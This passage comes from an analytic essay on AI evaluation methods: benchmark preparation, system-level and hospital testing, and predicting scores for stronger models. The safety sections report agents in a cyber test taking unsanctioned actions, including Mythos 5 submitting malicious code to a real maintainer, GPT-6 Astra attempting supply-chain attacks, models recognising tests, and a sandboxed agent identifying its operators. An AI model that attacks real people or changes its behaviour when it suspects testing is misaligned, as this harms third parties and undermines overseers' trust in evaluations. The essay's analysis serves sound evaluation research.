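Hardt asks whether we would prefer a better student who was less prepared for an exam or a worse student who had prepared more. For AI models, the answer depends on whether they will be trained further before use. A hospital that plans to train a model on its own records should want the better student, because the hospital will prepare it. A patient using a chatbot tonight needs the better-prepared one. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend their method as an addition to ordinary testing.

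Safety tests can require measuring a model's current behavior rather than its potential. An evaluator who wants to know whether a released model refuses dangerous requests needs to test it as released, because further training could change its refusals. A ranking also can't establish that any model is safe enough, since even the top-ranked model may be unsafe. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* similarly distinguishes using a benchmark to guide development from using it to certify that a system is ready. A regulator usually needs certification, which depends on a model's absolute level of performance.

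The evidence also comes from small models and mostly older tests. Zhang and colleagues used no model above 14 billion parameters, and they needed benchmarks with at least 1,000 training questions, so most were older multiple-choice tests. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and some commercial developers don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models. These results don't show that a small amount of practice would put the leading agents on an equal footing, especially if their developers have already spent heavily on similar tasks.

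### What could replace it for closed models and agents

The closest substitute would be for developers to fine-tune their models on their own servers, using practice material from the evaluator. They wouldn't have to release the model, but the evaluator would have to trust them to follow the procedure. Zhang and colleagues put the responsibility on developers and hope that this kind of testing will encourage them to make fine-tuning easier.

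Putting practice questions in the prompt is simpler than fine-tuning and works with any model, but a handful probably isn't enough. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included five examples in the prompt, and the newer models still led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Current models can read much longer prompts, so hundreds of examples might do more, but this would need to be tested against fine-tuning before anyone relied on it.

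Evaluators could also choose measures that depend less on practice. Dropping the list of options nearly removed the newer models' lead on MMLU, and perplexity predicted the potential of base models without any fine-tuning. Both methods require the probabilities a model assigns to text, which black-box access doesn't provide. Perplexity is also much less useful for models trained to follow instructions, for which its average τ with the later rankings was only 0.51. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang leaves open whether fewer training steps or better-chosen data could give similar benefits at lower cost.

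For agents, preparation includes tools and instructions as well as training. An evaluator could give every agent the same practice tasks and the same budget for improving its setup, then test it on new tasks. This would add equal tuning to the International Network's advice to keep tuning and test items separate. Differences in the developers' earlier training would remain. The argument from diminishing returns would apply only if the budget brought every agent close to the best it could do. Evaluators could check this by doubling the budget and repeating the test. If the order changed, the first ranking had still depended on preparation.

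## The view that every system has to be tested anew

An agent's rank can change when its developer gives it better tools or a larger budget, even if the model inside it stays the same. Some researchers conclude that an evaluation result applies only to one version of one system in one setting, so anyone who changes the version or the setting has to test again. On this view, a rural hospital can't rely on a test that a university hospital ran last year, even if both use the same model. Most of those who want repeated local testing still accept that benchmarks help buyers narrow their options, but they deny that a benchmark score can justify deploying a particular system.

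### Why a good model can make a bad system

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for this view with an example about hallucination. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on that model might invent a refund policy. An agent with access to the payment system might process the wrong refund or falsely claim to have processed one. A benchmark of history questions would be of very little use for predicting these refund errors.

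The surrounding components can also make a system safer than its model. Suppose a model invents a refund policy in 5% of conversations. If a shop adds a filter that catches nine in ten of these errors, its system fails in only 0.5% of conversations. A test of the model alone would give the same 5% for this shop as for one with no filter.

Singapore AISI wants evaluators to test the system as users encounter it, with the same filters, tools and memory of earlier conversations, but to replace connected services with faithful copies so that a test refund doesn't move real money. The test cases should come from the intended use, so software that writes medical notes would be tested on summaries of consultations instead of multiple-choice questions. The scoring also has to suit the system. If an agent must follow a set procedure, evaluators can check whether it used its tools in the right order.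 An agent with more freedom may reach the right result by another route, which the same check would wrongly mark as a failure.

Such tests have no universal pass mark. Singapore AISI suggests listing the failures that would be unacceptable however rarely they occur, and retesting until they no longer appear. For everything else, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same work, or with similar products.

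### Evidence from hospitals

Health-care researchers have pressed harder than most for local testing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluation should be specific to the place and task, and continue after a system goes into use. One of its examples is Epic's sepsis model, which warns hospitals that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, its area under the curve was 0.63, far below the advertised figure and not much better than guessing.

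Results also go out of date. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four machine-learning models through 1.83 million records over two and a half years. The models' performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year, as the mix of patients changed. A simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions found that using a model can also reduce its accuracy. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the records show a patient who had the danger signs but did well, and the danger signs become worse predictors.

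This is good evidence against relying on a single test of a prediction model, but weaker evidence about language models. A sepsis model learns its patterns from hospital records, so moving it to a hospital with different records is an immediate problem. A language model gets most of its medical knowledge from text, and that knowledge may carry over better between hospitals. Bielick and colleagues apply the same principles to both, but also report that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in health care used real patient data, so there is little evidence either way.

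Their radiology example holds however well knowledge carries over. One AI system reads scans at a wealthy academic hospital and at a community hospital where most patients are uninsured. The academic hospital uses it as a second reader for specialists, so evaluators there should test it on complex cases and compare it with the specialists. The community hospital's general radiologists have no specialists to consult, and many of their images are of lower quality. Evaluators there also need to know whether patients get results the same day, and whether the system saves them the cost of unnecessary follow-up scans. The two hospitals could agree completely about the system's accuracy and still reach different decisions.

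### Four ways a one-time test becomes invalid

*Beyond Static Snapshots* gives a more general account of how tests go wrong. A test has distributional invalidity if its inputs differ from those the system meets in use, for example when researchers write tidy questions but customers send half-finished complaints. It has temporal invalidity if a single measurement misses a change. It has scope invalidity if evaluators mark single answers but users depend on a long series of actions, and process invalidity if evaluators look only at the final answer, so that sound reasoning and a lucky shortcut get the same mark.

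The classification is more useful than the experiments that accompany it. They cover three models of two to three billion parameters, and the coding test has only 25 problems, so each problem is worth 4 points and some of the reported differences amount to a single problem. One result does show that an overall score can hide a large drop on one level of a test. During training on scheduling problems, a small Llama model's average accuracy fell from 42% to 36%, but its accuracy on the level where it had been strongest fell from 67% to zero.

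Researchers can test a system in its real setting without exposing anyone to its mistakes. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”*, describe shadowing studies, in which staff can see a model's output for evaluation but don't act on it. They also note that the same output matters more in some workflows than others. An error in a draft decision that a tired employee approves is more dangerous than the same error in one of ten documents on the employee's desk.

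### Systems that learn after release

Developers currently fix a language model's parameters before they release it, so evaluators test the same model that people use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if parameters kept changing during use. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns whenever a user accepts or corrects a suggestion.

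Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, many users object to its refusals, most for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns that complying usually satisfies people, so it refuses less often. Nobody attacked it or meant to change it, but the original result no longer describes how it behaves. This change is harder to undo than one that comes from a chatbot remembering a user's name or looking something up in a document. An operator can delete a document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a learned pattern from a model's parameters.

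Testing CodeBot constantly wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it would also learn from the tests and might just get better at passing them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the tested version and retesting it automatically if it drifts further. It also suggests logging what the system learns and checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind its refusals are still there, though none of these three methods is mature.

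The initiative acknowledges that frontier models don't yet learn this way at scale, so the argument is mostly a warning. But a weaker version applies to today's products, because an operator can rewrite a chatbot's instructions, connect a new tool or replace a filter without changing the model, and any of these changes can make last month's test result wrong.

### Safety results that didn't carry over

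The case for testing anew is strongest in safety, where evaluators want to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) compares the effects of several ways of training older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in a safety test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. This is the same problem as training on the test task, except that the inflated score is for good behaviour instead of knowledge.

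Other kinds of training did carry over. When the researchers taught a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Good behaviour can therefore generalize, which counts against the strictest form of the view. But an evaluator can't tell from a good score alone which kind of training produced it. To find out, the evaluator needs a test that doesn't resemble the training.

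Results from one model are also a poor guide to the next. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and its *Incident Report* counts 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for its model Claude Mythos 5. If both documents describe the same set of runs, the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other models together. The overall rate of 8% would then be a poor estimate for either group. The institute had also enabled internet access and disabled the usual cyber safeguards, so even the 21% rate doesn't apply to a product with those safeguards on.

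Some later models behaved more safely than their predecessors and others less safely, so evaluators can't assume that each generation is at least as safe as the one before. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new model attempted these attacks, which slip malicious code into software that other people rely on, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. When Anthropic replicated a different Mythos 5 incident in simulation, its newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often, though still at rates Anthropic found concerning.

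### Replaying one scenario with several models

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the most serious July run for the UK institute. They started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to the maintainer of a software project. Agents on long tasks keep a summary of their work so far, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet access. In separate runs, they stopped the task and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

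With about four edits, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would therefore have done well on a safety test of direct questions asked at the same point in the same scenario. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between words and actions depends on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

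### When a model recognises the test

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse. Improvements in Anthropic's training could explain this, but Opus 5.5 also mentioned more often in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and models that mention this generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains why newer models behaved better.

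Simple arithmetic shows why this matters for comparisons. If a model recognises a test in a share *p* of its runs, then

measured rate = p × (rate when aware) + (1 − p) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose two models both attack in 40% of runs when they don't suspect a test, and never attack when they do. The older model recognises the test in 10% of its runs and the newer one in 90%, so their measured attack rates are 36% and 4%. The newer model looks nine times safer on the same scenarios and scoring rule, although the two would attack equally often in ordinary use if neither suspected a test.

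An evaluator could count only the runs in which the model shows no sign of knowing it is being tested, but for the newer model that would leave only about 10 of every 100 runs. Even if the model attacked in none of those 10, its true attack rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, whereas 100 runs without an attack would lower that limit to 3%. The remaining runs may also be unusual, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

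Awareness may also make a model look less safe. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by saying that the maintainer was a simulated character, but its reasons were poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human developer who uses such assistants might have the same file. A model may therefore attack more readily if it believes people are simulated, but hold back if it believes someone is checking its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the setting is simulated, partly because some models say this in real use too.

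In April 2026, UK AISI measured awareness more directly in a study of whether models would sabotage safety research. Every model it tested could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real deployment data when researchers prompted it to. This shows that the scenarios contain clues, but not how often a model notices them unprompted. Agents can also search for clues. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that the institute placed in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

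Tests of ability suffer less when a model recognises that it is being tested. Recognising a chemistry exam doesn't give a model the answers, although a model could deliberately do badly. In a test of behaviour, recognition can change the behaviour that the evaluator is trying to measure. A realistic scenario may also stop working once later models learn what such tests look like, so evaluators have to replace scenarios even if nobody has leaked them.

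### When safety depends on limited ability

A safety conclusion can also stop being true without any change in how models behave. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, examined one such conclusion in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

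METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion like this carries over to weaker models but not to stronger ones. If the most capable model can't carry out a dangerous plan, a less capable one probably can't either. A more capable successor might, even if it has the same tendencies. So each advance in capability weakens the support for METR's agreement, and evaluators would need new evidence about alignment or safeguards. The increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is a reason not to assume that this evidence will be favorable.

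### Why repeated tests need a fixed protocol

One objection to this view is that testing everything anew makes change impossible to see. Suppose a hospital's chatbot scores 85% on a test in January, then 78% in June on a test with different cases and graders. The chatbot may have become worse, or the cases may have been harder. The hospital can tell which only if it kept part of the test the same.

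The limits on computation also have to stay the same between rounds of testing. In work summarised in *Updates on AISI's work*, the UK institute raised the usual limits on agents' computation during tests. This changed the agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. An evaluator who raised the limit between two rounds could mistake the effect of the extra computation for progress in the models.

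A purely local result is also of little use to anyone else. If a thousand hospitals each designed their own test, a hospital buying its first system would still not know which to choose. Singapore AISI acknowledges that results for whole systems are hard to compare across deployments, and calls for shared reporting standards. Jabbour and colleagues, who want much more testing in real settings, agree that standard benchmarks make fair and reproducible comparisons possible.

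Many hospitals wouldn't run the tests. In a survey of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias, and rural hospitals and those in poorer areas did so less often. Bielick and colleagues respond that we should question whether a hospital that can't afford to evaluate a system safely should use it. That may be right for a high-risk system, but patients also lose something if their hospital goes without a useful one. Their other suggestion, that vendors supply ready-made tools for local validation, is easier to accept.

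Some harms are too rare for any one hospital to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a serious error occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 cases with no such error. A hospital that sees 50 relevant patients a year would need 60 years to collect them. Bielick and colleagues propose that similar hospitals pool their validation data. This would help a great deal, but only if the hospitals defined and recorded errors in the same way, which would require the kind of common protocol that local testing was supposed to replace.

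### What to keep and what to renew

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows how a fixed procedure can work with changing content. The researchers divided the behavioural guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, 2,360 in all. They gave these prompts to 16 models from six developers, including earlier and later versions of the same product line, and used other language models to judge whether each answer complied. If a developer revises its guidelines, evaluators can replace the statements and prompts and keep the rest of the procedure.

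The results also show the limits of a fixed procedure. When each developer's own model served as the judge, Anthropic's models followed their developer's guidelines 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These figures don't rank the models by safety, because the guidelines and judges were different. The judges also read some statements too literally. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's statement about imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice. A fixed procedure would repeat this mistake every year. If evaluators keep the old answers, they can correct the rule and mark those answers again, so that results from different years stay comparable.

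A combined scheme could treat the parts of an evaluation as follows.

| Part of the evaluation | What to do with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the property and of a serious failure | Keep | A trend needs one subject |
| Marking rules, number of runs and computation limits | Keep, and re-mark or rerun old versions after any change | Otherwise a new rule can look like a new result |
| A hidden core of test cases | Keep for a limited time | It separates a change in the system from a change in the test |
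| Other cases and scenarios | Renew | Items leak, uses change and models learn to recognise tests |
| Instructions, tools, filters and memory | Copy from the current system | The result has to describe what people use |
| Pass mark | Set locally | The cost of an error depends on the setting |

When evaluators replace the hidden core, they should run the old and new cases on the same version of the system. If that version scores 84% on the old cases and 79% on the new ones, they should compare the next version's score on the new cases with 79%. For tests of behaviour, they should also report how often each model mentioned being tested, since a fall in harmful actions is weak evidence of safer behaviour if awareness of being tested also rose.

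After an edit to the instructions or a filter, operators can run a regression set (cases that the previous version handled correctly) instead of a full test. A new model, a new group of users or a new power, such as issuing refunds without approval, justifies testing the whole system again. So does a serious incident, a drop in monitored performance, or evidence that test items have leaked. The decline that researchers saw in hospital models at one year suggests that a result should have an expiry date even when none of these occurs.

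Conclusions that depend on a system's limited ability need their own trigger for retesting, because they can become false while its behaviour stays the same. The natural trigger is a specified increase in capability, after which the developer would have to make its safety case again. This works only if evaluators can measure the increase, and their scale may have been developed using models much weaker than the one they are testing.

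## Whether measurements set on older models hold for stronger ones

Full testing is slow and expensive, so evaluators may estimate a model's benchmark score from a few dozen items, predict it from the model's scores on other benchmarks, or have an existing model grade the answers. Each shortcut relies on patterns that evaluators found in older models. When a new model beats every earlier one, evaluators have only weaker models to calibrate these methods on, and the new model may not follow the same patterns.

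### Estimating a score from 50 items

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how well a model's results on a few items predict its score on a whole benchmark. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using item-by-item results from at least 84 models on each. Each method could use the complete results of one group of models, and estimated each remaining model's full benchmark score from its results on only 50 items.

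The simplest method is to calculate the percentage correct on 50 random items without using the other models' results. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 91%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 items.

More elaborate methods use the older models to reduce this error, some by looking for especially representative items and some by using item response theory. The researchers got better results with a much simpler method. They took 50 random items and fit a regression that predicts the full score from the results on those items. When they split the models at random, so that the new ones resembled the old ones, regression cut the error by an average of 37%. Repeating the procedure with 10,000 random sets of items and keeping the best set helped only slightly more,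 so the choice of items matters little.

They then made the test more like a real release by having the methods learn from the weakest half of the models and estimate the scores of the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
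| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best method using item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW (corrected average) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression went from one of the best methods to one of the worst, with nearly three times the error of a plain average. Of the ten methods that learned from older models, only AIPW beat the plain average overall. The methods based on item response theory came close to the plain average but did not beat it, so evaluators have no reason to prefer them to it.

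### Why regression fails and a correction doesn't

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to a general weakness of machine learning, which often works poorly on cases unlike its training data. That could happen here when all the older models got an item wrong. The item can't help a regression distinguish between those models, so it gets no weight, and a stronger model gets no credit for answering it correctly.

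Regression also tends to pull estimates towards the average of the older models. This is useful for similar models, because an unusually high result on 50 items is often partly luck. But suppose the older models average 50% and the regression keeps only 70% of any difference from that average. A new model that gets 90% of the items right would then receive an estimate of 78%, even if its true score is 90%. More items don't remove this kind of error, and in the study regression was still off by 11.1 points with 200 items.

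AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) uses the older models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. It learns from the 50 tested items how the new model's results relate to the older models' results, and then predicts how the new model would do on every item. The estimate is

average on tested items + (N − n)/N × (average prediction for untested items − average prediction for tested items)

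where N is the number of items in the benchmark and n is the number tested.

Suppose a new model is tested on 50 items from a 1,000-item benchmark and gets 84% right. The predictions average 78% for the tested items and 74% for the rest, which suggests that the sample was about 4 points too easy. The estimate for the whole benchmark is 84 + 0.95 × (74 − 78), or 80.2%. If an error lowered every prediction by 10 points, both averages would fall by 10 and the estimate would stay the same. If the predictions were useless and gave every item the same chance of being answered correctly, the correction would be zero and the estimate would be the plain average of 84%.

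This makes AIPW safe, but its power is limited. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the correction can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical error by only about 13%. The average reduction for stronger models was 12.6%, and it shrank to 2.3% with 200 items. Predictions were also less accurate for models whose pattern of successes and failures differed more from the older models' pattern.

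Testing more items, if the budget allows, may work better than using a more complex estimator. For stronger models, a plain average of 100 items was off by 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the sample beats every method even among similar models, but in their own averages for those models, regression with 50 items was off by 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average with 100.

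### Predicting one benchmark from others

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict missing benchmark scores from other overall benchmark scores instead of results on individual items. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, as of May 2026. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%) were available, and their software, BenchPress, predicts the rest.

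This is possible because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. In parts of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained over 90% of the variation between models. The first is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web searches by agents. It resembles the second dimension Burnham found in Epoch's data.

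The parts of the table with no missing scores are small, however. One has 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another has 13 benchmarks but only six models. Two factors would explain a good deal of the variation in any table that small, even one filled with random numbers. There is better evidence for two factors in a test where the researchers hid known scores and predicted them. The predictions were most accurate with two factors and got worse when more were added.

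BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)). This spreads out scores near 0 and 100, where a single point means more. It then rescales the benchmarks to make them comparable and calculates

predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + two-factor correction

The model's offset shows how much better or worse than average the model does overall, and the benchmark's offset shows how easy or hard the benchmark is. The correction captures the model's particular strengths. The software then converts the result back to a percentage. When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points.

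They also ran a stricter test on 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1, up to GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress learned only from models released earlier. The researchers then revealed a few of the new model's scores at random and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

These figures slightly understate the error, because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 30 known scores and five are revealed, the median of all 30 errors is about the 40th percentile of the 25 true predictions. With ten revealed, it's about the 25th percentile. Some of the improvement from 4.83 to 2.57 therefore comes from this counting. Even so, predicting scores to within about five points on most benchmarks after running only five of them would save a developer a lot of money.

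### Why the two findings are compatible

Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed", while Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend it for new releases, but the studies addressed different questions.

| | Prediction from 50 items | BenchPress |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the new model | Answers to 50 items from the same benchmark | Full scores on 1, 5 or 10 other benchmarks |
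| Older models | The weakest half on that benchmark | All models in the collection with an earlier release date |
| New models | The top 30% on that benchmark | 27 later releases, whether or not they were stronger |
| Reported error | Mean | Median, counting revealed scores as zero |
| Test of success | Beating a plain average, which misses by 4.6 points | Being close enough to help decide whether to run a benchmark |

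Five full benchmarks can contain thousands of answers on several subjects, so they provide far more information about a model than 50 items do. BenchPress could also use data from a new model's immediate predecessors, whereas the other study left a gap between the older and newer groups. The BenchPress results suggest that this matters, because predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed models with very similar scores or trained on the oldest third of the models instead of the middle third.

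The two studies report similar errors despite their different conclusions. One uses an error of 4.6 points as the baseline that other methods have to beat, while the other counts an error of 4.83 points as a success. One figure is a mean and the other a median, so they aren't strictly comparable, because a median is less affected by the largest misses. Whether an error of this size is acceptable depends on the decision, but it's small enough for a buyer to tell whether a model will score around 70% or 50%.

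It's too large for comparing the leaders. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, note that the best models commonly differ by only a few percentage points. BenchPress put 92.1% of pairs in the right order when their true scores were at least five points apart, but 83.8% when all pairs were included. If we treat these figures as simple averages, it was right about only 56% of the pairs less than five points apart, which is hardly better than a coin toss. (They are medians across benchmarks, so this is a rough estimate.)

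Better prediction can't completely solve this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points, so a forecast that matches one run exactly could still be wrong about the next.

### Stronger models and different models

A new model may be better than its predecessors, but it may also work differently, and these cause separate problems for calibration. Some evidence on improvement alone comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict how performance rises as developers use more computation. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, combined them with item response theory by assuming that

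θ = a × log(C) + b

where θ is ability, C is the computation used in training, and a and b are fitted to the results.

One study tried to predict which mixtures of training data would produce the best large models. It used 6,612 saved versions of models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures. The researchers used results from five of the mixtures to estimate the difficulty of 37,682 questions. For the other 20, they estimated each model's ability from 50 questions per benchmark, fitted a line to the estimates for smaller models and extended it to 1 billion parameters. The method matched or beat the usual ways of extrapolating on seven of the ten benchmarks. It failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the questions were too similar in difficulty to distinguish between models.

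Estimates of ability from easy questions also predicted results on harder ones, so measurements can carry over to stronger models when developers keep the training method much the same. But the models used to set the question difficulties apparently included some with 1 billion parameters, as large as the models whose results the researchers wanted to predict. An evaluator testing a new leading model has no comparable models to set difficulties with. Truong and colleagues also warn that difficulties measured in one setup may not apply in another.

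*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) covers more recent models and spans a change in how models worked. The researchers used models from one half-year to predict the abilities of those released in the next. In their best method, an LLM judge compared two models' correct solutions to the same easy problem and chose the model that seemed more capable. They converted these judgements into estimates of ability on harder problems, using earlier models for calibration. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming every new model was as capable as the average earlier one.

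This was the only method tested whose error didn't grow as new models moved further ahead of the best earlier model. It also did better than the simple assumption on coding tasks for six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

It failed badly, however, when the first reasoning models arrived in early 2025. On mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose estimates were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. In the one-parameter version of item response theory, an error of 2.5 units makes a 50% chance of answering a question correctly look like about 8%. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge still left a squared error of 3.37, so the extra text can't account for all of the error.

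A model that works in a new way may therefore be harder to measure than one that is only more capable. The evidence covers just one such change and a handful of models, but evaluators most need an early warning in cases like this, because an estimate that is much too low could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

An LLM judge that grades older models well can still fail on a better one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If we grade both models against the judge's answers, A scores 95, because it matches the judge on the 80 questions both get right and the 15 both get wrong. B scores only 85, because it shares just 5 of the judge's mistakes. The better model gets the lower score, even though the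 judge isn't biased toward models similar to itself.

Evaluators can correct for this by having experts mark some of the answers too. The judge marks a large number of answers, the experts mark a small random sample, and the evaluator uses the average difference between the two to adjust the judge's total. This is the same idea as AIPW, with the judge's marks in place of predictions. Dorner and colleagues asked how much expert work such a correction could save. They proved that the judge can stretch the experts' marks by a factor of at most

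1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate at marking than the tested model is at the task. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can at most halve the number of expert marks needed, however many answers it marks.

To see why, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge marks right and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time. The judge will reject 9 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 9 of the 90 right ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, so they don't help much in finding the model's errors. Here ρ² is about 0.39, and adding the judge's marks to 1,000 expert marks would be like having about 1,640 expert marks, a much smaller gain than the judge's 90% agreement with the experts suggests.

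The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the judge marks it as one or the other. The judge must agree with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator randomly chooses which answers the experts check, uses a correction that is right on average, and doesn't use the content of the questions to improve that correction. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for the standard form of correction.

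The factor was usually well below 2 in experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong marks, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2-7B. Sampling different types of question separately can avoid the assumptions, but it rarely helped much with the best models.

The most important exception is tasks that are easier to mark than to do. A judge with an answer key, like the one in UniFact that checks answers against stored references, may mark accurately even if it couldn't answer the questions itself. Software tests can also check code that the person running them couldn't have written. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for tasks like judging a medical opinion without a reference answer, but much less of one for arithmetic.

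### What would settle the question

Most of this evidence comes from old results that researchers divided into "past" and "future" after the fact. They could have chosen, even unintentionally, methods, benchmarks or models that made prediction look better or worse. Registering predictions before a model's release would be a stronger test. Researchers would publish their method, the older models' data and a predicted score for each benchmark, with a range that should contain the true score 90% of the time. If the method needs a few results from the new model, they would also fix in advance which items or benchmarks to run.

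Registration would also rule out help from memory. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from those of similar models, its median error was 3.50 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 without them. The names may have helped it recall published results, which wouldn't exist for a model that nobody had tested yet.

After the release, an independent group would run the full benchmarks under the registered settings and exclude the revealed scores when calculating the error. The group should compare every method with a plain average based on the same amount of testing, and report results separately for models that beat all earlier ones. It should also check how often the predictions rank the leading models correctly, since a small average error doesn't guarantee that. The test should cover more than one release, because a method can underestimate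 a new kind of model on many benchmarks at once.

For agents, the registered settings have to include the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably 22 agent benchmarks rank what they test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the scores for models by at most about 0.10, because much of the uncertainty comes from testing too few scaffolds. A prediction about a model could therefore look wrong only because the evaluators used a different scaffold.

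If registered predictions were accurate for several models that beat all their predecessors, including one trained in a new way, evaluators would have good reason to trust calibration on older models. If the predictions failed only after a change like the arrival of reasoning models, evaluators could still use them for ordinary releases and run full tests whenever a developer changed its training method, but they would have to rely on developers to tell them about the change.

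## What shared training data and shared errors do to evaluation

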